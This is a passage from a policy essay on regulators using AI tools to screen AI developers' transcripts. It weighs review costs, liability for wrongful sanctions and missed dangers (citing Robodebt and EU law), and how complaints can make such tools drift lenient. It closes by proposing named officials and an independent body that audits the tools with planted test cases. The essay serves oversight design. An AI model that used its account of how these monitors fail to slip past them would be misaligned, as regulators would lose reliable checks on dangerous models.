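Karanicolas points out that a meaningful review may take as many hours as doing the work without AI, which would eliminate the promised savings. He suggests that agencies might ban AI from some highly sensitive enforcement work except as a research tool for staff. His argument is nearly decisive for an agency with 100,000 small cases, but a regulator of AI developers can save time in the search and spend it on the few findings that might lead to an order. If a tool reads 1,000 transcripts and an official then spends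 two days on the worst three, the official has still avoided reading the other 997.

### Who answers for a mistake?

If a developer's automated compliance checks miss a danger, the developer is responsible, as it would be for an employee's mistake. A private auditor is liable to its client under their contract, and to others only as far as professional negligence law allows. A regulator that relied on the developer's checks or the auditor's work has still made its own decision, as did the American officials who relied on ChatGPT when they cancelled humanities grants.

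An authority that imposes a wrongful sanction has to pay for it, but not necessarily for every loss it caused. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia thought that people who had paid false debts had a good claim to get their money back. But it considered their negligence claims weak and doubted they could show that the government had owed them a duty of care. The claimants added a claim for misfeasance, the deliberate or reckless abuse of public office, only after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. The EU also has to compensate for damage its institutions cause, but its courts require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the claimant. A developer that lost six months of sales because the authority made an honest error in a difficult technical judgement might get back only its fine.

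People harmed by a danger the regulator missed would find it even harder to win a case against the regulator. They could sue the developer, but courts are generally reluctant to hold a public authority liable for failing to prevent harm by someone else, and US law shields federal agencies from many claims about how they use their discretion. Officials therefore face more pressure over false accusations than over missed dangers. A wrongly accused developer will complain at once, while the public may never learn that a tool had cleared a dangerous model. Officials who respond to complaints will gradually make the tool more lenient. To counter this, a regulator could investigate after every serious incident whether its tools had been used on the model, what results they had produced and who had dismissed any warnings.

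Named officials also need to be responsible for the tool and its use. One could answer for the tool's error rates and another for each decision that relied on it, so that neither can blame the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary findings against former agency heads, who could otherwise avoid them by leaving their jobs.

An agency may also be slow to admit that a tool doesn't work. As Karanicolas notes, appeals can last for years, and admitting that a tool was unfit could undermine every pending case that relied on it. The people who run the tool therefore shouldn't decide whether to retire it. The Royal Commission suggested giving a separate body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality and fairness. To oversee an AI regulator, such a body would need access to the transcripts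 and the planted cases, and staff who could run the tests themselves.
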